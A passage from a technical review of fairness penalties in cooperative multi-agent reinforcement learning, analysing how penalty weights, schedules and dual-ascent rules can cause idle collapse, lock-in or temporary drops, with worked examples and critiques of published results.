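| Loss of exploration | Stuck at any level | Equal or unequal | Barely changes, even if the reward does |
| Early lock-in | Often high | Unequal | Stays unequal |
| Temporary drop | Falls | Varies | Recovers |

In *DECAF*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) study teams in which each agent rates its own options and a central program then assigns the actions. In their Job task, adapted from Jiang and Lu's scheduling task, four agents compete for one rewarding cell, the job, over 100 steps. Kumar and Yeoh compared their own method with adapted versions of two earlier ones.

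| Method | Total | Lowest-earning agent | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Yeoh, separate estimates of return and fairness | 88.6 | 18.1 | 13 |
| Jiang and Lu, adapted | 94.9 | 0 | 1,683 |
| Zimmer and colleagues with α-fairness, adapted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The variance in the second row is close to 1,688, which is what it would be if one agent had earned the entire 94.9. One agent therefore evidently held the job almost all the time, so this row shows an unequal lock-in with a high return. The third row shows trivial equalisation and has the lowest variance in the table.

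A heavy demand for equality probably did not cause that zero. Agents that fail to learn a task also end up equal, and these agents had less guidance than usual. The Job task normally gives agents an extra reward based on their distance from the job, but Kumar and Yeoh cut its weight to 0.01 for this method. They point out that a method that optimises fairness over the rewards themselves has trouble using such guidance. The same method earned 80.6 with a generalised Gini function instead of α-fairness.

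Grupen and colleagues saw this in a game where three pursuers chase one evader. They measured unfairness by how much an agent's identity reveals about its reward, with 0 being the fairest. When the pursuers' speed fell below 0.9 times the evader's, even teams trained without any fairness term scored as fairer, because they caught the evader less often and all the pursuers shared equally in the failure.

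At higher speeds, the same teams settled into a lasting unequal division of labour. Two pursuers drove the evader towards the third, which made most of the catches. The designers did not choose which pursuer took that role; it emerged during training. Slower pursuers could not succeed without such roles, so a lasting unequal division can also be useful specialisation.

### Why the first improvement can lower the score

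Trivial equalisation can begin with the first thing an agent learns. Untrained warehouse robots act roughly at random and deliver almost nothing, so their delivery counts are nearly equal. Then one robot happens to deliver a parcel. The team's return rises by 1, but the fairness penalty also rises because this robot is now ahead of the others. If the penalty rises by more than 1, training makes the robot less likely to deliver again. The same happens to any other robot that discovers how to deliver, and the team goes back to delivering almost nothing. The penalty would shrink if the other robots caught up, but they would have to do so before training made the first robot stop delivering.

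The minimum β for this to happen depends on the measure. When four robots have delivered nothing, the first parcel changes the shares from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0). The table assumes the small constant usually added to the denominator.

| Penalty based on | All idle | After the first parcel | First parcel lowers the score if β exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gaps between pairs | 0 | 3 | 0.33 |
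| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.19 | 5.33 |
| 1 − Jain's index | 1 | 0.75 | Never |

The thresholds differ more when the first improvement is small. If it is worth only a tenth of a parcel, the Gini coefficient still jumps to 0.75, so its threshold falls to 0.13. The variance shrinks with the square of the amount, so its threshold rises to 53. Measures that ignore scale are therefore especially risky at the start of training, when improvements are small and the mean is close to zero.

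The last row depends on that constant, which makes the first parcel count as progress towards equality. If the programmer instead treats an idle team as perfectly equal, the first parcel raises the penalty from 0 to 0.75, and the threshold is 1.33, the same as for the Gini coefficient.

This may be why heavy penalties did no visible harm in Ekpo and colleagues' hospital simulation. Fixed weights of 10 and 30 were associated with higher success rates for the three agents, 87 and 90 per cent instead of 83. The shared reward is 1 for each step of progress. If the program gives an idle team an index of 0, the first completed task raises the index to 1/3, which adds another 10 to the score at a weight of 30. If it gives an idle team an index of 1, the same task lowers the index to 1/3, which takes 20 off the score. The results fit the first convention better. Either way, they show that a large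 fixed weight does not always cause collapse.

### Random starting values

Kumar and Yeoh describe the problem similarly. They write that "the zero vector is perfectly fair" and that any change from it can bring a large penalty, so agents learn to avoid beneficial actions. To prevent this, they begin each episode (one run of the task) as if the agents had already earned something. In the Job task, each agent's record starts at a random number between about 2.6 and 3.4.

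If the robots start with equal amounts above zero, the first gain raises inequality less under a measure that ignores scale, such as the Gini coefficient. When all four robots start at 3 and one gains 1, the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.06. When they all start at zero, it is 0.75 after the same gain.

Raising every record by 3 would leave the variance unchanged, so the starting values matter only because they differ. Suppose the records are 2.7, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. A gain of 1 for the lowest robot raises the variance by 0.04, while the same gain for the highest raises it by 0.29. If the records were equal, a gain of 1 for any robot would raise it by 0.19. The average increase across the four robots is still 0.19, but the agents now have a reason to prefer one recipient over another. A small enough gain for the lowest robot even reduces the variance, so doing nothing is no longer the fairest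 choice.

Fictitious earnings would distort the allocation if they lasted, so Kumar and Yeoh combine them with fading totals, which keep 99.5 per cent of each record from one step to the next. After the Job task's 100 steps, 61 per cent of a starting value remains, although they say the fading effectively scales the starting values down to zero over an episode. But the remaining differences between agents are below 0.5, which matters little when each agent earns about 20.

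Kumar and Yeoh report that the two changes made learning much more stable, especially with variance as the fairness measure. They did not use random starting values with α-fairness, because its logarithm is too sensitive near zero.

Random starting values change the beginning of every episode throughout training, while a schedule changes the penalty's weight as training progresses. Both reduce the penalty on an agent's first success, but only random starting values also help when a trained team begins a new episode from zero.

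### A game of working or idling

A small game shows when a schedule can help. Two robots each choose whether to work or stay idle. If both stay idle, their returns are (0, 0). A robot that works alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both work, the returns are (8, 2), because the first robot has better equipment. The team's score is its total return minus β times the gap:

- Both idle: 0
- One works: 3 − 3β
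- Both work: 10 − 6β

When β is below 1, a robot improves the score by starting to work, whatever the other robot does, so ordinary learning leads both to work.

When β is between 1 and 5/3, joint work still scores higher than idling, but a robot that starts working alone makes the score negative. At β = 1.5, for example, joint work scores 1 and working alone scores −1.5. If both robots are idle, neither can improve the score by starting work alone, so they can get stuck. A low starting weight avoids this because the robots learn to work together first. When the weight then rises to 1.5, neither can improve the score by stopping.

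When β is between 5/3 and 7/3, idling has the highest score. At β = 2, for example, idling scores 0 and joint work scores −2. But once the robots are working together, none of them has a reason to stop alone, because the score would fall to −3. A schedule can therefore bring them to joint work and keep them there, even though idling scores higher under the final reward.

When the penalty weight β is above 7/3, a robot improves the score by leaving the joint work. At β = 3, joint work scores −8. If one robot stops, the score rises to −6, and if the other then stops too, it rises to 0. A schedule that ends at this weight only delays the collapse. If training finishes soon after the weight reaches its ceiling, the schedule can appear to have prevented the collapse.

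| β | Both idle | One works | Both work | Working pays if the other robot works more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 7 | 0% of the time |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | −2 | 75% |
| 3 | 0 | −6 | −8 | Never |

The last column comes from letting the robots choose at random. If they work with probabilities p and q, independently of each other, the expected score is

(3 − 3β)(p + q) + 4pq

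The first robot raises this by working more often if 3 − 3β + 4q is positive, or q > 3(β − 1)/4. At β = 1.5, robots that start by working half the time would escape the trap without a schedule, but those that start by working a tenth of the time would fall into it. Real tasks are usually closer to the second case, because an untrained agent has to get a long series of actions right before it earns anything.

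The formula also shows how much both robots should be working by the time the penalty weight reaches its maximum. If the maximum is 1.5, both should be working more than 37.5 per cent of the time. A schedule based only on elapsed training time can raise the weight too early if the task is harder than expected.

Joint work becomes fragile as β nears 7/3. At β = 2.3, the first robot does better by working only if the second works more than 97.5 per cent of the time. If exploration during training leaves the second robot idle in 3 per cent of runs, the first does better by stopping. An algorithm that changes both policies together could also find idling directly. When β is between 5/3 and 7/3, the robots therefore work together only as long as training fails to find the policy with the highest reward, which is idling.

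A schedule can therefore stop a team from getting stuck during learning, but it doesn't help if the final reward is highest when the robots do nothing. In this game, any ceiling above 5/3 gives (0, 0) a higher reward than (8, 2), even though both robots do better under (8, 2). The remedy is a lower ceiling or a different fairness term, such as a welfare function.

Whether the ceiling is too high also depends on which other allocations are possible. Suppose the robots could learn to share equipment, with returns of (5, 4). This scores 9 − β, which beats (8, 2) once β exceeds 1/5 and beats idling until β reaches 9. A ceiling of 3 is then reasonable, because the best policy scores 6. Starting at 3 would still keep untrained robots idle, because working alone scores −6. A slow ramp helps because, while β is between 1/5 and 7/3, the robots are rewarded for sharing equipment and don't yet have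 a reason to stop working. But if they haven't found (5, 4) by the time β passes 7/3, they begin to leave.

Guarantees about learning do not necessarily remove the trap. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised algorithm that never lowers the team's objective from one update to the next and converges towards Nash equilibria, where no agent can improve that objective by changing its policy alone. With a gap penalty and β above 1, both robots staying idle is an equilibrium, so an algorithm with these guarantees could stop there. The trap does not arise under the paper's own objective, a welfare function that scores (3, 0) higher than (0, 0).

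### When agents stop exploring

Removing the fairness penalty may not restore a team whose policy has already collapsed. At β = 1.5, two robots that rarely work learn to work even less. Suppose each eventually works once in a thousand runs, and the designer then sets β to 0. Working is now clearly better, but the robots almost never try it, and they work together only once in a million runs.

The update also becomes small. In a common type of policy with two actions, the expected update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of working. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so the same advantage produces an update roughly 250 times smaller. The robots now stay idle because they learn too slowly, even though the reward no longer favors idleness. A rule that lowers the penalty weight only after a collapse may therefore act too late.

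Welfare functions can have a related weakness. The update that Xu and colleagues use, like other α-fair methods, gives the most weight to the worst-off agent. This helps if that agent is exploring, but if it has stopped, the team's update depends mostly on an agent whose experience contains little to learn from.

A schedule for the fairness weight also interacts with the schedule for exploration. Kumar and Yeoh, for example, reduce the share of random decisions to 5 per cent over the first half of training. If the fairness weight became large only in the second half, agents would already have settled into a division of work and would seldom try a different one. A low initial weight protects against idleness, but it gives agents time to settle into an unequal division.

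Such a division can persist even if sharing would lose the team almost no reward. In another of Kumar and Yeoh's tasks, four agents compete for one job over 100 steps. An agent can take the job only if the job was free at the start of the step, so each handover wastes a step. Four equal turns would need three handovers and still leave 97 productive steps. The adapted version of Jiang and Lu's method earned 99.9 in total and left the lowest earner with 0. Kumar and Yeoh's methods earned about 96, with about 22 for the lowest earner. To start sharing, the agent with the job has to give up a step of reward before any other agent can benefit.

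### When a heavier weight made a network less equal

The clearest example of a heavier fairness weight reducing equality comes from computer networking. In *Fair-Aurora*, Mbrice and Liu (2026) studied Aurora, a program trained with PPO that controls how fast a computer sends data. Several data streams, called flows, often share one network link, and a program trained alone may not learn to leave bandwidth for the others.

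Mbrice and Liu penalized each flow by β times the amount by which its throughput (the data it delivers per second) exceeded its estimated fair share of the link. They trained a separate policy for each value of β and tested it against one unmodified Aurora flow over 50 episodes of 400 time steps. Total throughput stayed at about 3.5 megabits per second.

| β | Jain's index | Penalised flow (Mbit/s) | Unmodified flow (Mbit/s) |
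|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

Jain's index rose as the penalty weight went from 0.5 to 2, then fell sharply at 5. At that weight, the link stayed busy and the penalised flow took nearly nine tenths of the throughput, which rules out trivial equalisation. The result looks more like lock-in in favour of the agent the penalty was supposed to restrain.

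Mbrice and Liu suggest the cause is an opening phase without a penalty. In each test episode, one flow has the link to itself for the first 50 steps. It can't exceed its fair share during this phase, because its fair share is the whole link. The policy trained with β = 5 may have learned to speed up aggressively while alone and then keep its rate when the second flow arrived. They recommend applying the penalty from the first step, or penalizing the flow afterwards for what it did while alone.

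This opening phase resembles a schedule, but it recurs in every episode while β stays fixed throughout training, so an agent can learn to exploit it. A ramp over training starts with a low weight only once, and a standard learning algorithm doesn't plan around the later increase. Habits formed under the low weight can persist, but the agent didn't learn them to avoid a future penalty. The collapse at β = 5 is therefore weak evidence against ramps over training.

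The explanation is also incomplete because it is unclear why a heavier penalty would make a flow keep more than its share for the remaining 350 steps, when the penalty applies throughout them. Aurora's reward includes 10 times its throughput. If the penalty uses the same units, each unit above the fair share adds 10 to the reward and the penalty subtracts 5 even at the heaviest weight, so taking more still increases the flow's reward.

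A second series of runs gave a similar result. Instead of using a fairness penalty, Mbrice and Liu increased the penalty for lost data from 2,000 in the original reward to as much as 16,000. Jain's index rose from 0.820 to 0.873 as this penalty went from 4,000 to 8,000, then fell to 0.832 at 16,000. They explain this fall the same way, but the retrained flow got 1.1 megabits per second and its competitor 2.4. The retrained flow therefore yielded too much bandwidth rather than seizing the link early and holding it.

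Chance is another possible cause, since Mbrice and Liu trained only one policy for each weight. Two unmodified Aurora flows scored 0.901, higher than any of the penalised versions, so the rise from 0.806 to 0.876 shows only that some penalties did less harm than others. The policy with β = 2 also did worse than unmodified Aurora against a flow using CUBIC, a standard method for controlling the sending rate, taking 13 times the CUBIC flow's throughput compared with 9.5 times for unmodified Aurora.

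Other studies also found poor results with heavy fairness terms. Grupen and colleagues found that weighting similar behaviour too heavily made pursuers less successful than a strict fairness constraint did, and one QMIX run in Alqithami's shipping study had perfect equality but the worst return. Alqithami also notes that overly aggressive schedules slow early convergence. A slow run can look like a collapsed one if training stops too soon.

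### A drop that recovered

A heavy fairness weight can also cause a temporary fall in performance. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) presents SHED, in which a teacher program chooses training environments for a single student agent. Fairness here concerns the student's progress on different test environments, not how a team divides a reward.

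After each training environment, the teacher receives as its reward the student's total improvement minus a weight times the coefficient of variation of the improvements. Li and colleagues set the weight to 10 in an experiment with a simulated lunar lander. The student's performance fell rapidly, then rose steadily on all the test environments. It finished above every competing method.

Li and colleagues think the early drop helps the teacher avoid large fairness penalties later. Suppose, for example, that the student's scores on three environments change by +3, −1 and +1. The total improvement is 3, but the coefficient of variation is 2, so the teacher's reward is 3 − 20 = −17. If all three scores instead fall by 2, the total is −6 and the coefficient of variation is 0, so the teacher's reward is −6, which is higher than its reward for the uneven improvement.

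The teacher can recover that loss. Its reward counts changes in the student's performance, which add up over the full training run to final performance minus initial performance, apart from discounting. A fall of 6 followed by a rise of 6 therefore adds up to zero. If the student improves evenly as it recovers, the fairness penalty is also small, so the teacher has a strong incentive to restore the student's performance after the drop.

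Most cooperative teams get no reward for improvement. A warehouse robot earns a reward for each parcel it delivers, and it isn't credited later for parcels it missed while its performance was down. If the penalty makes idling the best policy, or if the robots have stopped exploring, more training won't bring their performance back. SHED shows that an early fall under a heavy weight isn't proof of collapse, but the recovery it reports depends on a reward for improvement.

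## How the penalty weight is set during training

The simplest rule keeps the weight of the fairness penalty fixed throughout training. Other rules change the weight according to how much time has passed or how unequal the agents currently are. At regular intervals, perhaps every hundred episodes, the training program measures inequality and sets the weight for the next interval. In the formulas below, βₖ is the weight after the kth check, Iₖ is the inequality at that check, c is the highest inequality the designer accepts, and b is the maximum weight.

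### Four rules applied to the same readings

The table shows the penalty weights that four rules produce from the same eight invented readings of the Gini coefficient in a team of four robots, with c = 0.2 and b = 2. In real training, each weight would influence later readings, but the readings here are fixed so that the rules can be compared directly.

| Check | Gini coefficient | Constant | Ramp | One-way rule | Dual ascent |
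|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.50 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

A constant weight, βₖ = b, does not depend on anything that happens in training. In the table it is 2 from the start, when the robots can barely deliver a parcel. With a Gini penalty, any weight above 1.33 makes a four-robot team's first parcel lower the score. A smaller constant would avoid this but might be too weak to change an unequal division later, so the designer has to search for a value that works.

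There may not be one. Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, tried constant weights of 0, 1 and 4 on a simulated hospital team whose members had different skills. They subtracted

β × (αG + (1 − α)M)

where G is the Gini coefficient of the agents' workloads and M measures how far tasks went to agents other than the most skilled. With α = 0.7, the Gini coefficient was 0.32 without a penalty, 0.40 at a weight of 1 and 0.35 at a weight of 4. In a second series it rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and then 0.37. The table of results labels that series as penalising workload alone but gives α as 0, which in the formula removes the workload term altogether.

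Neither series shows that a heavier penalty makes workloads less equal. The two series have the same reward at a weight of 0, so the difference there between 0.27 and 0.32 is presumably chance, and the other differences are not much larger. Each figure is an average of only four runs, and the agents completed the task in about a tenth of episodes.

A linear ramp depends only on how long training has lasted:

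βₖ = b × min(k/K, 1)

K is the check at which the weight reaches its ceiling, here the eighth. Alqithami's shipping study uses both a ramp like this and a one-way rule. In the table, the ramp stays below 1.33 until after the fifth check, which gives the robots time to deliver their first few parcels. But the weight is only 0.75 when inequality peaks, and inequality has already fallen to zero by the time the weight reaches 2. The designer also has to guess K in advance, and if the robots needed ten checks to learn to deliver, the full penalty would arrive before they were ready.

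The one-way rule responds to inequality, but only upwards:

βₖ = min(b, βₖ₋₁ + η × max(Iₖ − c, 0))

The step size η, which is 2 in the table, determines how much the weight rises when inequality exceeds the target. At the second check, inequality is 0.3 above the target, so the weight rises by 0.6. After the weight reaches 2, it stays there, even though the last three readings are below the target.

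Random variation alone can therefore push this weight to its ceiling. If the readings alternate between 0.1 and 0.3, they average exactly the target of 0.2, but every second reading adds 0.2 to the weight, which reaches 2 after 20 checks. With dual ascent, the low readings would cancel the high ones.

*CARGO* (2026), a study of ships that train models by exchanging updates with one another, uses a similar rule. Its fairness weight grows whenever the ships' average participation in training falls below a target, and a surplus counts as zero. Because the rule uses the average, a ship that always takes part can offset one that never does, and the weight may not respond to that inequality.

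Dual ascent lets the weight fall as well:

βₖ = min(b, max(0, βₖ₋₁ + η × (Iₖ − c)))

The method comes from constrained optimisation. The designer wants the highest return among policies whose inequality is at most c, and combines these aims in one score, return − β × (inequality − c), where β is the penalty weight. The agents change their policies to raise this score, and the program then raises β if inequality is above c or lowers it if inequality is below c. If training settles with β below its maximum, either inequality equals c or β is zero. So when a productive allocation keeps inequality well below c, β falls to zero, which removes the penalty and any advantage from idling.

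The weight accumulates past excesses, so it responds late. In the table, it is still 1.2 after three readings below the target. Starting from 2, it would take ten readings of 0.1 to fall to zero. Such delays can produce cycles. In the game of working or idling, with a target gap of 3, the weight would rise until the robots stopped working, then fall until they started again. If no policy the agents can learn meets the target, the weight rises to its ceiling and stays there, so dual ascent ends up applying a constant penalty.

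Both adaptive rules set the weight from inequality alone. The final inequality reading of 0 could come from robots that share the work equally or from robots that deliver nothing. In either case, dual ascent lowers the weight, while the one-way rule keeps it at 2. Lowering the weight may help an idle team recover if it is still exploring.

Early in training, an idle team produces low readings, which usefully keep both adaptive weights near zero. But the team's first parcel produces a reading of 0.75, and two such readings would raise either weight from 0 to its ceiling. A smaller step size, or readings that cover many episodes, would make such a jump less likely.

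### Outdated estimates and outdated penalties

Changing the weight changes the reward that the agents have been learning to predict. Suppose inequality is 0.4 at every step of a 50-step episode, and the weight rises from 1 to 1.5. The return from the start of the episode falls by 0.5 × 0.4 × 50 = 10, even though the agents behave as before.

Until the value network catches up, its predictions are too high, so everything the agents do looks worse than expected. PPO then makes their recent actions less probable, including good ones. Many implementations subtract the batch average from the advantage estimates, which removes any error common to all steps. But here the error shrinks from 10 at the start of the episode to 5 halfway through and almost nothing at the end, so subtracting the average removes only part of it.

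The same effect can make a training curve misleading, because the penalised reward drops by 10 even though the robots deliver just as many parcels. Telling a collapse from a heavier penalty requires separate curves for the team's return and for inequality.

One remedy is to change the weight slowly. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form of dual ascent for safety constraints in which each agent has its own weight. The weight changes by a small amount once per episode, while the value network updates at every step, so the weight is nearly constant as the network learns. The drawback is that the weight responds slowly to a division that has already become unequal.

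Another remedy is to estimate the task return and the penalty separately and combine them only when choosing actions. If an action has an estimated task return of 10 and an estimated total inequality of 4, its score is 8 when the penalty weight β is 0.5 and 2 when β is 2. The program can update the score as soon as β changes, without retraining either estimate. The method in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* works this way. It has a separate output for the constraint and multiplies that output by the current weight.

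Changing the penalty weight during training causes a further problem for algorithms that reuse old experience, such as QMIX, which stores past episodes in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. If each stored reward already includes the penalty, the buffer mixes penalties computed at different weights. Suppose it contains many copies of the action just described, half recorded at β = 0.5 and half at β = 2. QMIX would learn a value of about 5, which is correct for a weight of 1.25 but not for the current weight of 2.

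During a steady ramp, the agents learn from a weight that lags behind the current one by about half the period the buffer covers, so the ramp is gentler than it looks. But when dual ascent lowers the weight to get an idle team acting again, the buffer keeps supplying heavy penalties from before the change. The buffer contains a mix of old and new weights until the weight has settled and newer episodes have replaced the old ones.

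The program can avoid outdated penalties by storing the task reward and the inequality measurement separately and applying the current weight each time it samples an episode. Outdated penalties are much less of a problem for PPO because it discards each batch after a few passes.

### Dual ascent in a simulated hospital

Ekpo and colleagues' AdaFair-MARL applies dual ascent to workload in their simulated hospital. Three agents with different skills have to fetch a board, place it under the patient, perform chest compressions, fetch a breathing mask and give rescue breaths, in that order. With J for Jain's index of their workloads, the training reward is

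team reward − β × (target − J)

The penalty weight starts at 0. Each update adds 0.01 times the shortfall below the target, or subtracts 0.01 times the surplus, and keeps the result between 0 and 20.

One mathematical reason for choosing Jain's index is that if two divisions of work both meet a target for the index, their average does too. Ekpo and colleagues prove this and show that dual ascent has a well-defined solution, provided the return and the fairness constraint also depend on the policy's parameters in a suitably simple (convex) way. They acknowledge that neural networks don't normally satisfy this condition. The case for the method therefore depends on its results, which come from five runs of 1.25 million steps for each setting.

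| Rule | Target for Jain's index | Final weight | Task success | Jain's index | Episodes meeting the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | 0 | 0.83 | 0.33 | – |
| Constant | None | 10 | 0.87 | 0.43 | – |
| Constant | None | 30 | 0.90 | 0.47 | – |
| Dual ascent | 0.85 | 20.0 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 99% |
| Dual ascent | 0.75 | 7.4 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 99% |
| Dual ascent | 0.65 | 5.6 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 100% |
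| Dual ascent | 0.55 | 3.6 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 100% |

Neither constant penalty caused a collapse, although both applied from the first step. With dual ascent and a target of 0.85, performance dipped during training and then recovered, and the agents finished with far more even workloads than under any constant weight. The improvement over constant penalties was statistically significant at targets of 0.85 and 0.65, but at 0.75 and 0.55 the results varied too much between runs for it to be significant.

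The constant runs probably used a different penalty from the adaptive runs, in which case the weights are not comparable and the jump from 0.47 to 0.93 may not be due to the adaptive weight. Ekpo and colleagues take the constant baselines from their skill-alignment study, where the penalty combines the Gini coefficient with skill mismatch. They also report runs of AdaFair-MARL under the name Fair-GNE, where they describe the constant penalties as Gini penalties.

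The final weights support the same conclusion. With a target of 0.85, the weight ended at 20 in every run, so the penalty was effectively constant in the later part of training. With the same formula, a weight of 20 should give an index between those for constant weights of 10 and 30, unless how it reached 20 made an enormous difference. A run with a constant weight of 20 and AdaFair-MARL's own formula would settle the question, but Ekpo and colleagues do not report one.

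The weight may also have risen too fast to count as a gradual schedule. If Jain's index stayed at 0.33, each update would add about 0.005, and the weight would reach its ceiling of 20 after roughly 3,900 updates. Ekpo and colleagues describe updating the weight after each simulation step, in which case it would reach the ceiling within the first 0.3 per cent of training. But their written-out algorithm updates the weight after whole episodes. With one update per 50-step episode, reaching the ceiling would take about 16 per cent of training.

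The weight stayed at 20 even though the average index of 0.93 was above the target of 0.85, which should have led dual ascent to lower it. The reason may be that the reported index describes workloads at the end of an episode, while the constraint averages the index over all the episode's steps. Suppose three agents each complete one task in turn. The index is 1/3 after the first task, 2/3 after the second and 1 after the third. The workloads end up equal, but the three values average 0.67, which is below the target, so the weight rises. A target of 0.85 is therefore much stricter for the average over steps than for the final index.

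The formula also adds a bonus when the index is above the target. If the program applies the formula at every step, a weight of 20 and a target of 0.85 give perfect equality a bonus of 20 × (1 − 0.85) = 3 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for completing a task. Agents that have shared the work evenly could then gain by delaying the end of the episode. This might be why success was lowest at the strictest target, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

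The figures reported for the target of 0.75 are inconsistent. If 99 per cent of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, the average would have to be at least 0.74, but the reported average is 0.67. At a target of 0.65, every episode reportedly met the target, yet the average is 0.64. The mismatch is larger for the Fair-GNE runs, where 95 per cent of episodes reportedly met a target of 0.75 but the average index is 0.44.

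Idle episodes could explain the 0.67 if the program recorded them as 0 in the average but counted them as meeting the target in the percentage. About a tenth of episodes would have to be idle. In the Fair-GNE runs, however, nearly 40 per cent would have to be idle, and the team succeeded 91 per cent of the time, so this can't be the whole explanation. More likely, the averages and percentages come from different episodes or different calculations. Until that is clear, the averages are the safer guide, and by that measure the team missed the target when it was set at 0.75.

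### A tolerance band around the mean

A single team-wide penalty does not identify which agents should change. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, combine dual ascent with a separate charge for each agent. They draw a band around the mean share μ and measure how far each agent's share lies outside it:

eᵢ = max(|xᵢ − μ| − tμ, 0)

The tolerance t sets the width of the band. If four robots deliver 0, 4, 6 and 10 parcels and t is 0.2, the band runs from 4 to 6. The first and last robots each fall outside it by an excess of 4, and the other two have an excess of 0. In the version with individual penalties, each robot's penalty is β times its excess, divided by the number of robots outside the band. The first and last robots therefore each receive a penalty of 2β, and the other two receive none.

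To adjust the weight, Nguyen and colleagues calculate how unevenly the excess itself is spread:

H = ½ × Σᵢ |eᵢ − ē|

where ē is the average excess. Every few episodes the program divides H by the number of agents, compares the result with a permitted level, and raises or lowers the weight accordingly. For the four robots the excesses are 4, 0, 0 and 4, so ē = 2 and H = 4.

This measure can miss serious inequality. If two robots deliver 10 parcels each and the other two deliver none, all four are 4 parcels outside the band. Their excesses are equal, so H is 0, the best possible value, and dual ascent would lower the weight. In a later proof, Nguyen and colleagues count only the amount by which a share exceeds the band, which is more sensible because H would then be 4 here. Their main definition, however, also counts shortfalls.

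They added the method to several existing algorithms and averaged 100 runs of each. One test was Jiang and Lu's scheduling task, in which four agents compete for a single resource. The figures below give the result without the added constraint, then with it. COMA is an algorithm that estimates each agent's contribution to the team's return, and WQMIX is a variant of QMIX.

| Base algorithm | Share of time in use | Lowest-earning agent | Highest-earning agent | Coefficient of variation |
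|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.03 | 0.83 → 0.61 | 1.43 → 0.99 |
| Jiang and Lu | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.52 | 1.04 → 0.81 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 → 0.78 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.11 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.98 |

Adding the constraint to COMA and to Jiang and Lu's method reduced inequality and barely lowered use of the resource. Even in the best case, though, the highest-earning agent received about ten times as much as the lowest. When Nguyen and colleagues added the constraint to Zimmer and colleagues' method, the lowest-earning agent still received almost nothing.

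WQMIX changed in the opposite direction. Without the constraint, the agents left the resource idle most of the time and shared the little they earned fairly evenly. With it, they were more productive but much less equal, and the lowest-earning agent received half as much as before. It is not obvious why a fairness constraint would do this. WQMIX's H was already close to zero without the constraint, and Nguyen and colleagues say that their method reduces to the base algorithm when inequality is within the permitted level. Something else about the training may have changed, or the penalty weight may have pushed the agents out of their idle routine early in training.

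Nguyen and colleagues also varied the ceiling on the weight from 2 to 20 in their version of Zimmer and colleagues' method. The final return hardly changed. Inequality stayed high under low ceilings, fell as the ceiling rose, and levelled off at a ceiling of about 12 to 15. Under centralised training, inequality spiked early and came down faster when the ceiling was higher. A high ceiling evidently need not cause collapse when the weight starts at zero and rises only in response to inequality. But they did not compare this with a constant weight on the same measure, so the experiment can't show whether starting at zero prevented collapse.

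### Changing the update instead of the weight

Some methods adapt to inequality without a penalty weight. Xu and colleagues' α-fair algorithm gives more weight to a poorer agent's gains, and the difference shrinks as the agents draw level, so the designer does not have to schedule the change. With α = 1, the poorer agent's gains have five times the weight of the richer agent's at (10, 2), but only 1.2 times at (6, 5).

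Kim and Sycara's method instead adjusts the gradients, which are the directions in which a small change to an agent's policy would raise a return fastest. Each agent has one gradient for its own return, g_own, and one for the team's average, g_team. When the two conflict and the agent is earning less than the average, the update is

g_own − (g_own · g_team / |g_team|²) × g_team

The dot denotes the inner product, which is negative when the gradients conflict. If a policy has two adjustable numbers and the gradients are g_own = (−1, 2) and g_team = (1, 0), the inner product is −1 and the formula gives (0, 2). The agent drops the part of its preferred change that would hurt the team and keeps the rest. For an agent earning more than the average, g_own and g_team swap places in the formula.

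If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction leaves nothing and the agent stops learning, no matter how unequal the division is. Kim and Sycara also concede that the recurring conflicts their convergence proof relies on may not occur in practice. When the gradients do not conflict, the update is a fixed mixture of the two. The team gradient's share of that mixture was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.8 depending on the game, so the method still has a constant to tune.

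The tests used three games in which every agent has its own reward, with four runs per game. In Coins, each of two agents earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Fifteen out of sixteen coins are green, which gives the green agent a large advantage. In Cleanup and Harvest, two of the four agents start closer to the apples than the others. The table gives the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns.

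| What agents learn from | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's average return | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Own return | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Own return with inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Fixed mixture of both gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| Kim and Sycara's method | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

Much of the improvement in Coins and Cleanup came from mixing the two gradients, without any special handling of conflicts. Handling conflicts helped further in all three games, though only modestly in Cleanup. In that game, the method matched the average return of agents trained on the team's return alone, and its lowest-earning agent earned more than the lowest-earning agent under any of the alternatives.

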